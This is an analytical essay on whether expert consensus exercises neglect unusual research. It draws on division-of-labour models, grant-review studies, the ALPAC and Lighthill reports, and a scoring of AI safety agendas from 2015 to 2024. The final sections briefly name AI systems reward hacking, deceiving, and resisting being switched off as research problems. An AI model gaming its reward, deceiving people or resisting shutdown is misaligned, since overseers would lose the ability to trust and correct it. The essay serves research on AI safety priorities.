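With 15 people on A and 5 on B, the chance that both methods fail is 0.43 × 0.81, or 0.35, so the chance of at least one success is 0.65. Moving five people from A to B helps because the last five on A added only 0.02 to A's chance of success, whereas the first five on B give B a chance of 0.19. An even split does nearly as well, and choosing it doesn't require knowing which method is better. If a panel ranked the methods wrongly and sent all 20 people to B, the chance of success would be only 0.29.

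If B's ceiling is 0.03, moving five people to it does harm. A's chance of success still falls by 0.02. B succeeds about 2 per cent of the time, but A has also succeeded in more than half of those cases, so B adds less than 0.01 to the chance that at least one of them succeeds. B had no researchers to begin with under either ceiling, so a method has to be promising enough as well as neglected to justify a bet.

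Moving even one person from A to B is worthwhile only if B's ceiling is at least about 3.3 per cent. Experts who put a long shot's ceiling at 2 per cent therefore disagree with those who put it at 5 per cent about whether anyone should work on it. Probably no panel can tell such small chances apart.

Kitcher derived a general rule from curves of this shape. The field should divide when ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ and p₂ are the two ceilings, N is the number of researchers and k measures how quickly the methods respond to extra people. In the example, k is 1/5 and kN is 4. When B's ceiling is 0.3, the difference between the logarithms is 0.69, so the field should divide. Division is therefore better in a large field whose methods respond quickly and have similar ceilings.

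To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods can't both work, which affects how many people should work on a long shot. With B's chance of success capped at 0.03, his rule would assign two or three people to B, because B would succeed only when A had failed. If the methods are independent, nobody should work on B. A neglected bet is therefore worth more when it would work in exactly the cases where the popular approach fails.

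Kitcher also imagined chemists who cared only about winning a prize. If a method works, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a method becomes less attractive as more chemists choose it. If only one method can work, as he assumes, 20 such chemists choosing between A and B (with B's ceiling back at 0.3) would settle with 15 on A and 5 on B, a good division that the high-minded chemists had missed. Each would then have about a 3.8 per cent chance of winning, and nobody would gain by switching.

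Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that real science has an incentive of this kind. The priority rule gives credit for a discovery only to whoever makes it first, and he thought this especially well suited to spreading resources efficiently across research programmes. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, replied that this defence assumes findings will replicate, even though the rule discourages scientists from checking whether they do. Competition can therefore leave useful work neglected even without a panel.

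If competition already spreads researchers across topics, a list backed by grants could undo some of that by making a crowded topic attractive again. But real scientists, unlike the chemists in Kitcher's example, have to find out how promising each method is.

### Explorers and followers

Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists who learn as they go. They placed 10,201 possible research approaches on a grid, with similar approaches side by side, and set each one's height by how important its results would be. Most of the grid was flat, with two hills. "Followers" preferred neighbouring approaches that somebody had already tried with better results, while "mavericks" preferred neighbours that nobody had tried.

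Ten mavericks found both summits in 99 per cent of runs, while 200 followers found both in only 12 per cent. A group of 400 followers explored 17 per cent of the approaches on the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28 per cent. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks also helped the followers to discover more. If so, a consensus exercise that turned even a few mavericks into followers could deprive a field of much more than those people's own discoveries.

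That conclusion depended on a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, examined the original code and found that followers would also move to an approach that was only as good as their current one. A follower alone on the flat ground therefore moved back and forth between two places. With the error fixed, 100 followers explored 23 per cent of the hills on their own and 21 per cent when 50 mavericks were present. The mavericks still made discoveries, but they didn't help the followers.

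Alexander and colleagues also tried a group in which every scientist steered away from any colleague whose work came too close, and occasionally guessed which way was uphill. A hundred of these scientists found both summits in a median of 37 steps, compared with 54 for a hundred mavericks. A field may therefore not need mavericks to cover neglected approaches. People with ordinary attitudes can do it if they know what their colleagues are working on and avoid duplicating it.

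The benefits also depend on the shape of the landscape. When Alexander and colleagues made the value of each choice depend unpredictably on many others, scientists who copied others' improvements did about as well as those who worked alone. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone can know which kind of landscape a real field has. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, thought some of the original modelling choices implausible and built another landscape on which explorers and followers benefit from dividing the work under some conditions. Some models therefore support the case for mavericks, but a funder can't use any of them to determine how many to support.

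### Agreeing too early

A field can also drop a good idea because its members learn from one another too quickly. Zollman (2007) studied this with a model borrowed from economics. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains it with doctors choosing between a familiar drug that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug they believe is better, then updates that belief using their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If the new drug is better but everyone gives it up after a run of unlucky results, nobody collects any more data on it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

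When each doctor hears from only two neighbours, unlucky results spread less easily and somebody is more likely to keep testing the new drug. Zollman found that less connected communities reached the truth more often but took longer.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulation with a wider range of settings. When they raised the new drug's success rate from Zollman's 50.1 per cent to 51 per cent, ten poorly connected doctors were less than two percentage points more likely to get the right answer than ten fully connected ones. At 52.5 per cent, the advantage disappeared. It was also smaller in a bigger community. With 100 doctors and the original drug, fully connected doctors got the right answer 99.1 per cent of the time in an average of 20 rounds, while poorly connected doctors got it every time but took 1,977 rounds.

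Isolation therefore helps only when researchers are few, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. AI safety research may often fit that description, since success is hard to measure. But Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities the models represent. They also point to better remedies than isolation, such as having researchers keep testing an option that looks worse. In all the models they discussed, however, a community needs differing beliefs for a while before it agrees.

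Unlike the doctors in this model, who share results, panellists in consensus exercises mostly share opinions. If a field abandons an idea because of a vote, it may have even less evidence than the unlucky doctors had.

The most popular real example of agreeing too early has not held up well. In 1954, an American specialist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people. His method was unsuited to detecting the bacterium that Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered in the 1980s, which is the main cause of stomach ulcers. Philosophers, including Zollman, blamed Palmer's influence for the decades of delay. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed the English-language literature from the ten years before Palmer's paper and found that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory.

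Researchers had some reason to doubt that bacteria caused peptic ulcers. Earlier scientists had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results, while an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to treat ulcers. The case still shows that a field can neglect a correct idea for decades, but it doesn't show that rapid agreement caused the neglect. Radomski and colleagues suspect that clear examples of rapid agreement having this effect are hard to find.

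### How an exercise can help neglected work

Researchers can crowd into popular work without a panel's help, as Kitcher's chemists did. In the example of methods A and B, an exercise that persuaded five of the 20 people on A to move to B would raise the field's chance of success from 0.59 to 0.65. To give that advice, the panel would need to know how many people already worked on each method and judge where the next few would add most, which is a different question from which method is better.

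Some exercises have identified real gaps, as the James Lind Alliance's did with non-drug treatments. But coordination matters most for work that needs several people to make progress. In another version of Kitcher's model, the first few researchers on a method add very little, then progress speeds up and finally levels off. Nobody gains by being the first to leave the popular method, even if the field would benefit from ten people leaving together. Kitcher's solution was laboratory directors who can move their whole group. A panel whose list led to a joint call for proposals might have the same effect, whereas one small grant to a lone researcher could be wasted.

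A deadline can justify concentrating on one method. If researchers have only a tenth of the time and so do a tenth of the work, n/5 in the formulas becomes n/50. Putting all 20 on A would then give a 0.20 chance of success, while putting 15 on A and 5 on B (with a ceiling of 0.3) would give 0.18. The twentieth person on A now adds about two thirds as much as the first, so moving anyone to a method half as promising would lower the chance of success. In the drug simulation with 100 doctors, full contact was about a hundred times faster but led to an error in fewer than one run in a hundred. Someone who expects dangerous AI within two or three years could reasonably accept the loss of some neglected bets, provided they trusted the panel to identify the better method.

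### What would support each premise

Organisers would have to publish every expert's marks to show that scoring penalises ideas with a few strong supporters. If it does, we would expect some ideas with several top marks to be missing from the list and some with none to be on it. Organisers could also ask the same experts to divide an imaginary budget however they liked, which would let an enthusiast put everything on one idea. If both methods produced the same list, the cap on marks would have made little difference.

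If resources follow the list, funding and staff numbers should rise faster for listed topics than for similar topics left off it. Researchers who moved to a listed topic should also be able to name the project they would otherwise have worked on.

The argument assumes that the work listed by a consensus exercise grew at the expense of neglected bets, meaning that those bets lost money or people, or grew less than they otherwise would have. Evaluators could look for researchers who left a neglected line of work for a listed one, and for proposals that a funder rejected after the exercise but would have accepted under its earlier rules. If the field grew and the neglected lines kept growing as before, that assumption would be false.

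The claim that neglected work had more to offer is the hardest to test, because average results are weak evidence of what the next grant would achieve. A funder could use a lottery to choose among borderline proposals on both listed and neglected topics. If the neglected projects later produced more per dollar, the premise would hold for that funder at that time. This test would be slow and expensive for long shots. If each had a 3 per cent chance of success, a funder would have to support 99 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

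## Evidence that expert judges disfavour unusual work

The crowding-out argument assumes that averaged scores favour work nobody dislikes. This is easiest to test in grant review, because funders keep each reviewer's marks. The results apply only roughly to consensus exercises, because grant reviewers judge a particular plan rather than a whole topic. But the judges are the same kind of people, and funding depends on their decisions.

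### Novel proposals in a medical competition

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment within a funding competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The school recruited 142 of its own scientists as judges, many of whom had never published on such diseases, and gave each a random batch of 15 proposals. The judges gave 2,130 scores in total, rating each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what the other judges thought.

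Judges were harder on proposals close to their own field, and the closest judges scored about one point lower than the most distant ones. Because judges received random batches of proposals, closeness itself must have caused the gap. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more flaws. In Austria's technology survey, self-rated experts were more optimistic than other respondents, but the two findings are compatible because a specialist can be optimistic about a field and still see flaws in a particular proposal.

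To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with terms from the standard medical index. A proposal was rated more novel if more pairs of its terms had never appeared together in a published paper. Among proposals with similar topics, authors and presentation, the most novel scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel. The most novel fifth accounted for most of this difference. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

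That is a large effect, but it depends on the adjustments. It comes from the 689 scores for which Boudreau and colleagues had details of the proposal's author. Without adjustment, the gap is only 0.25 points, which could be due to chance. They prefer the adjusted figure because it compares like with like. But someone reading the competition's final ranking would hardly have noticed that novel proposals did worse. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel proposals produce less on average, in which case the low scores were deserved.

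The experiment gives little support to the idea that averaging scores causes the penalty for novelty. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that funders hurt novel ideas by averaging scores, because such ideas are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. If so, judges should disagree more about novel proposals, with a few enthusiasts outvoted by sceptics. But the experiment's judges gave the most novel proposals scores that were no more spread out than those for the rest. The penalty seems to have come from judges in general, so a different way of combining their scores would not have removed it.

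### What judges do with each other's scores

Members of a Delphi panel see the group's answers before they vote again. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) tested how seeing other experts' scores affects reviewers of research proposals. In two competitions, 369 reviewers produced 761 reviews of 97 proposals, using scales of eight or nine points. Most reviewers then saw a range of scores that supposedly came from other experts, and could change their own. The researchers had made up these scores without regard to the proposal's quality.

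Reviewers who saw scores lower than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, compared with reviewers who saw scores in line with theirs. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45. Their written comments suggest this is because reviewers who saw lower scores tended to look for weaknesses they had missed, whereas some who saw higher scores just said they trusted their own judgement.

This asymmetry is uncertain because the two groups were not fully comparable. Reviewers who had started near the top or bottom of the scale mostly couldn't be shown both higher and lower scores. Among reviewers who had given middling scores, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference well within the margin of error. The gap was wider, at 0.91 down and 0.51 up, when Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's responses to different proposals.

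Even the largest of these gaps implies a small effect on a Delphi panel. If panellists see the median, about half of those who disagree with it are above it and half below. An idea that divides the panel would lose about 0.2 points on average (half the difference between 0.91 and 0.51), while an idea everyone agrees on would lose nothing. That loss could change a close ranking, but it would not move a strong idea to the bottom. It would hurt novel ideas in particular only if they divided panels more than other ideas do, and in the medical competition they didn't.

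### Ideas that nobody submits

Scores can't show a bias against ideas that researchers never put forward. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) looked for such ideas by studying what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. They identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

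After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Most of the new authors had done little or no work in the subfield before. The increase among non-collaborators was about 38 per cent for papers in the most cited 1 per cent and close to zero for papers in the bottom half.

Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Few of the stars had a formal role in rejecting outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel and only three had edited a journal. The increase was largest where the star had been most eminent, which also fits the conclusion that outsiders had been reluctant.

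A priority list signed by a field's leaders could discourage outsiders in the same way, even if no reviewer ever marked down an unusual proposal, though the study doesn't test this. The newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions rather than neglected topics, and they brought in ideas from elsewhere. While a star was alive, the subfield therefore mainly missed out on new approaches, which a list of topics would not show.

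Large size may also make a field harder to enter. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. The ranking of the 50 most cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next in a subject that publishes 1,000 papers a year (a correlation of 0.25), but much less in one that publishes 100,000 (0.74). Chu and Evans counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without citing the papers it had built on. The share of disruptive papers was 49 per cent in the smaller subject and 13 per cent in the larger one.

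Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers and reviewers fall back on familiar work, and that too many new ideas compete for attention at once. But a large field still produces far more disruptive work in total, with 13,000 disruptive papers (13 per cent of 100,000) against 490 in the smaller field. The return on each extra paper falls, and a hundred times as many papers brought only about seven times as many of the most disruptive ones. Age may explain part of the pattern, as Chu and Evans acknowledge in their supplement, because small, new fields may try many approaches before settling on a fruitful one.

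AI tools may now be narrowing research too. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, in a collection of 41 million. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, but research that used AI covered a nearly 5 per cent smaller range of topics. AI works best where data are plentiful, which may draw people towards established questions. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so part of the difference may come from who they were and what they already studied.

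### Evidence that reviewers choose well

The best evidence that expert judges have no general bias against unusual work comes from journals. In *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues examined manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if its references combined journals that authors rarely cite together. Novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted than less novel ones, even when reviewers liked both equally. The sample included 20,538 submissions to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to physics journals, according to the University of Michigan's *Journal editors, reviewers don't show bias against novelty* (2022).

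*Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, an earlier analysis of two life science journals, found that the leading journal was 18.5 percentage points more likely to accept the most novel fifth of manuscripts than the least novel fifth. The middle-ranking journal showed no preference either way. Wadley notes in the university's account that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. The same was true of grant judges, so two quite different sets of reviews count against the idea that a few enthusiasts for novel work are being outvoted.

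An analysis of 700,000 publications, described in Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022), found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers. Wang and Veugelers, in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that novel papers tend to appear in journals whose papers attract fewer citations. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with an average citation rate 18 per cent lower than that of the journals publishing comparable papers, according to Social Science Space. Researchers with novel papers may have submitted them to less prominent journals in the first place, or tried the prominent ones and been rejected.

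NIH reviewers also predict impact better than critics often suggest. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* lists several studies in which review scores predict later impact, including Li and Agha's comparison of more than 130,000 funded grants. Grants scored about ten percentile points worse led to 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. These figures compare applicants with similar track records, so reviewers were doing more than rewarding famous names. Grants with worse scores also led to 19 per cent fewer papers of very high impact, which suggests that reviewers can recognise more than safe, minor work.

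*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* re-analysed the same data and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Among the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better (lower is better), the scores did little to separate productive projects from unproductive ones. According to The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don’t Predict Success*, Ferric Fang and his co-authors pointed to many projects with poor scores that did very well and others with outstanding scores that produced little.

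The two findings are compatible. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so a 15 per cent difference is about 44 citations, but the standard deviation was 574. Scores can therefore help a funder who supports thousands of projects, even though they are of very little use for predicting which of two good proposals will turn out better.

### How reviewers can be right overall and wrong about the unusual

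Reviewers might rank ordinary proposals well but misjudge unusual ones, and a study of all proposals together would barely show it. Suppose 90 per cent of proposals are ordinary and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 with later results, while the scores of the unusual 10 per cent have no correlation with results. If scores and results have the same averages and spreads in both groups, the overall correlation is 0.45. An evaluator would report that review works reasonably well, even though the scores did not predict results for unusual proposals.

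Citation counts can make the problem even harder to see. Wang and Veugelers found that novel papers vary more in how often they are cited and take longer to be recognised. It took at least nine years for moderately novel papers to become more likely than others to be among the most cited. Li and Agha counted citations up to 2013 for grants awarded as late as 2008, which is too soon to judge unusual work from the later grants. Their data also contain no rejected proposals, so an idea that every reviewer wrongly dismissed would not appear.

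Journal reviewers also see finished work, so they can tell whether an unusual combination of ideas produced a result, while grant reviewers have to guess. Unusual projects reach a journal only if somebody funded and finished them. Wadley adds that journals seem to favour novel work that is well connected to the existing literature, which may be a different kind of work from the most novel fifth of the medical proposals.

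The grant evidence is the better guide to consensus exercises, because both involve judging research that nobody has done yet. It suggests that panels probably mark down the most unusual ideas, mainly because judges in general find them less convincing. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the best experiment gives either 2.67 points or 0.25 depending on the adjustments. No study here shows that the ideas marked down would have been worth funding, so we can't yet tell how much of the effect is bias and how much is good judgement.

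### The ALPAC report on machine translation

Historical cases can show what happened to research after experts judged it a poor investment. In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American government agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation over roughly the next decade, most of it on systems that combined a dictionary with grammar rules written by hand.

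Progress in machine translation was slow, and some of the doubts came from inside the field. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of its first full-time researchers, argued that good translation needs knowledge of the world. To translate "the box was in the pen", a machine has to know that a box is more likely to be in a playpen than in a writing pen.

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies funding machine translation research. John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, chaired the seven-member committee, which included linguists, a psychologist and two people who had worked on machine translation, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger.

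The committee's 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that the government had no shortage of human translators. Readers understood raw machine output less well than human translations, and correcting it by hand used up most of the time and money that machine translation was meant to save. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

It recommended continued government spending, including support for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science that funders should not judge by its practical value for translation. The topics it listed included grammar, meaning, statistics and even experiments in translation. It also recommended work to help human translators, such as better glossaries, faster production and ways to measure a translation's quality. It suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational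 linguistics, more than the average of about $2 million a year that machine translation had been getting.

Funders acted on the report's negative findings much more readily than on the rest of it. American government support for machine translation had begun to fall before the report, but it then shrank to very little for more than a decade. Few researchers wanted to be associated with the subject. In 1968 their professional society, the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, dropped "Machine Translation" from its name.

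Machine translation later succeeded, mostly by other methods. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, to have a computer work out how often each word in one language corresponded to each word in the other. To translate a French sentence, the program looked for the most probable English sentence, given those correspondences and how English sentences usually run, so nobody had to write rules of grammar. From about 2014, neural networks that learn from even larger collections of translated text did better, and Google began switching its translation service to them in 2016.

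On one reading, ALPAC closed a promising field. Even the old approach proved more useful than the committee expected. Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project, developed a rule-based system called Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought in 1976. From 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and repetitive sentences. The committee had set a high standard, useful translation without human editing, so it gave little credit to partial successes like these. It also measured demand by what agencies then paid translators to do, but cheap translation has since created new demand from people who would never have hired a translator to read a web page.

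The opposite view, that ALPAC rightly ended a failing approach, has better support on the technical question. Hand-written rules never produced good general translation, despite decades of further work in Europe and Japan. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, had suggested something like the statistical method in 1949, but the field soon dropped the idea. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM, who later revived it, wrote in 1990 that the real obstacles had been slow computers and a lack of machine-readable text. More money for translation in 1966 would have done little about either. The IBM group also borrowed its methods from speech recognition, so the breakthrough didn't depend on continuous translation research.

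That last point supports ALPAC's case less than it seems. In 1969 Pierce published a scathing letter about speech recognition, and Bell Labs largely stopped working on it. The work continued elsewhere, including at IBM, but if every funder had shared Pierce's opinion, the methods that eventually solved translation might have taken longer to appear.

The committee therefore seems to have been right about the dominant approach, and the damage came mainly from how funders used its report. Had they followed all of it, they would have funded work on statistics and small experiments in translation, which is closer to what eventually succeeded than anything the field was doing at the time. ALPAC is weak evidence that experts dislike unusual ideas, because machine translation in 1966 was an established, well-funded programme. The neglected idea was Weaver's, which translation researchers had abandoned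 without any committee telling them to.

### Lighthill's one-man review

Britain's 1973 Lighthill report had a similar effect but was based on much less work. ALPAC's seven members spent about two years on their subject and used cost figures and reading tests, whereas Lighthill worked alone and relied mostly on publications and correspondence.

Lighthill's main technical argument was sound for the programs of the time. Many of them solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps and 100 billion billion sequences of twenty. Methods that did well on toy problems would therefore fail on realistic ones unless people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. He didn't foresee how far programs could learn which choices were worth exploring,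 as the Go-playing programs of the 2010s did.

In the years after the Lighthill report, the Science Research Council supported AI at only a few universities. Large-scale government funding resumed in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for a new generation of computers. As with ALPAC, some of the work that the report favoured later did better than the work it condemned. Today's neural networks descend partly from the computer models of the nervous system that Lighthill praised. But he valued those models for what they could teach psychologists and biologists, so he can't take much credit for predicting their use in AI.

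A committee should be less exposed than a single author to one person's blind spots, and ALPAC's evidence was certainly better than Lighthill's, but its effect on funding was no milder. Lighthill's report was at least printed with comments, including Donald Michie's argument for continuing the research that Lighthill wanted to cut.

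## AI safety agendas of 2015 to 2024 compared with what followed

ALPAC and Lighthill judged research programmes that already existed. In 2015, researchers began publishing lists of AI safety problems, many of which had received little attention. Enough time has passed to compare these lists with the work that followed.

The first agenda came out of a January 2015 conference held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in 2015, set out topics ranging from unemployment to computer security, with input from attendees. It gave these topics as examples and did not rank them, so the more than 8,000 people who signed an open letter based on it were supporting a general direction.

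Later lists mostly claimed less. The next one, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), presented five problems as ready for experiments and spoke only for its six authors. A later revision, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), also spoke only for its four authors, two of whom had worked on the 2016 list. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) is the longest list and has 42 authors, 16 of them in advisory roles. It took no vote, but mainly included problems it considered "relatively undisputed".

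These last three were therefore proposals by a team, not consensus exercises, but other people treated them as the field's agenda. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and discusses its five problems in turn. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the 2016 and 2021 lists to introduce AI safety. A small group can apparently set a field's agenda without consulting other researchers if its list is clear and comes early.

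### Principles that nearly everyone could accept

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held another conference in January 2017, this time at Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the participants agreed on 23 principles. Before the conference, the organisers drafted a list from published reports, surveyed the participants and revised it. Small groups then discussed the principles, sometimes producing several versions of the same one. A final survey measured support for each version, and every principle on the published list had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

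A neglected research direction could hardly pass that test, and the principles that did pass were very general. In the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), five of the 23 principles concern research, and only one of those lists any research questions. The technical questions are how to make AI systems robust, so that they do what we want without malfunctioning or getting hacked, and which values they should have. A funder can't use these questions to choose between two projects, because almost any safety project might make a system more robust.

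Signing the Asilomar principles did not commit anyone to much either. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed even though he was bothered by one principle, which he thought implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Most signatories were not specialists; *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, an encyclopaedia article, counts 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. FLI calls the principles one of the most influential sets of governance principles, but they gave researchers almost no guidance on what to study.

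### Scoring the lists

The other four lists are specific enough to score by a single rule. A problem counts as having substantial work if, in 2026, several independent groups were still developing methods or tests for it, under any name, on general-purpose AI systems such as language models. It counts as having little work if the work had stopped, stayed very small or continued only on other kinds of system. Borderline cases are marked as doubtful. The scores cover only technical problems: the ten long-term computer science topics from 2015, the five problems from 2016, the 14 that Hendrycks and colleagues argued for separately, and the 13 challenges that Anwar and colleagues call fully technical.

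| List | Authors | Claimed wide agreement? | Substantial work by 2026 | Doubtful | Little work by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues, 2015 | 3 | Yes, through the open letter | 6 of 10 | Linking formal specifications to physical systems; stopping AI from acquiring resources | Verifying systems that modify themselves; foundations of reasoning and decision-making |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 6 | No | 3 of 5 | Avoiding side effects | Safe exploration |
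| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Conference participants | Yes | Too general to score | | |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | 4 | No | 10 of 14 | Rare extreme events; turning values into action; unintended consequences | Using AI to clarify human values |
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | 42 | No | 11 of 13 | How models learn from examples in a prompt; trade-offs between safety and performance | None |

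The six successes from 2015 are predicting how learned concepts carry over to new situations, teaching AI human values, containing AI systems, detecting anomalies and security holes, making sure systems don't resist being switched off, and studying AI that improves itself. The three from 2016 are preventing reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task), supervising systems whose work takes a lot of effort to check, and handling situations unlike those in training.

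The share of problems with substantial work rises from 60 per cent for the first two lists to 85 per cent for the last. The later lists had less time to go out of date, and by 2024 most of the 13 technical challenges already had a large literature, which Anwar and colleagues cite at length. Predicting that an active topic will still be active two years later takes little foresight, so the rise doesn't show that the later lists were better chosen.

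The rule also measures only activity. A problem can attract hundreds of papers without anyone getting closer to solving it, so these figures are a better measure of uptake than of hit rate. They don't measure whether the research would have happened without the agendas.

Another scorer could reach different totals. The references in the 2024 list document many of these lines of work up to that year, but the scores for the two years since are based on looser judgement. If every doubtful case counted as a success, the first two lists would score 80 per cent. Robotics researchers still work on safe exploration, which fails only because the rule is limited to general-purpose systems.

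Hindsight can also make an agenda look more predictive than it was. In 2015, Russell and colleagues asked how learned versions of human concepts would behave in radically new contexts. Someone who knows that language models later misapplied their safety training in unfamiliar languages will read this as a prediction, but the question could have fitted many other outcomes. Their list was also broad enough that later agendas with a different emphasis fit inside it, which makes it hard for the list to be wrong. For example, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many of its own directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities.

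### Problems that outlived their proposed solutions

The lists look less successful when judged by the methods they proposed rather than the problems they named. Avoiding side effects is the clearest example. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that knocks over a vase because the direct route is quicker and nobody told it to avoid the vase. Designers can't list everything a robot shouldn't break, so one proposal was to penalise any change to the robot's surroundings.

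Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box by the direct route, which breaks a vase, and 9 for going around the vase. A penalty of 3 points for a broken vase cuts the direct route to 7, so the robot goes around. But if the penalty applies to any difference from how the room looked at the start, the robot also loses points when someone moves a chair, and has a reason to stop them. Designers can instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. That comparison also fails if the robot is already carrying something heavy, because suddenly doing nothing could mean dropping it.

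Researchers developed better penalties over the next few years, mostly in small simulated worlds. In one test, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, an agent must cross a space without changing anything irreversibly. By 2024, Anwar and colleagues were discussing this work mainly as a source of ideas for language model agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. They suggested that such an agent could also ask its user what they meant, or follow a written instruction to be cautious. The problem had become more pressing because people were giving agents vague instructions and access to real tools, but the work that the 2016 list encouraged had contributed little to solving it.

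Safe exploration became less prominent for a different reason. A robot that learns by trial and error may try something disastrous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. In 2016, capable AI seemed likely to learn this way. Language models instead got most of their early abilities from existing text, which involves no dangerous experiments. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described a real danger but misjudged which technology would lead, a mistake that also made some of the Japanese forecasts wrong.

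Amodei and colleagues offered ten possible remedies for reward hacking. At least two resemble later practice: training a model of what people want before using it to train the AI system, and leaving a deliberate loophole to see whether the system uses it. Others, such as preventing an agent from learning how its reward is calculated, attracted much less interest. Their list of problems would have been a good guide for a funder, but dividing the money evenly among the remedies would have put much of it into methods that few people took up.

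Even a well-chosen problem can be framed too narrowly. Amodei and colleagues classified accidents by where the technical design process went wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of their problems with real cases to look for difficulties that this classification leaves out.

### What the lists said about five central topics

Five topics that were central to AI safety research by 2026 show more precisely what the authors foresaw:

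| Topic | 2015 | 2016 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Absent; suggests inferring preferences from behaviour | One of several ways to supervise AI | Treats human approval as a target that models may game | Main safety method, and a challenge of its own |
| Interpretability | Absent | One line under related problems | No heading, but calls for tools to inspect models | A challenge of its own |
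| Deception by models | Absent | A passing worry about agents avoiding traps | A named danger | Discussed under agents |
| Reward hacking | A reason to study how AI learns values | One of the five problems | Included as "proxy gaming" | Discussed under agents |
| Language models | Absent | One passing mention | Used as examples | The whole subject |

The largest omission was language models. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues mentioned them only to say that one might confidently produce offensive text. They said they were concentrating on other kinds of system, including agents that learn from rewards. Like Gordon and Helmer's panels in 1964, they were extrapolating from what they already knew.

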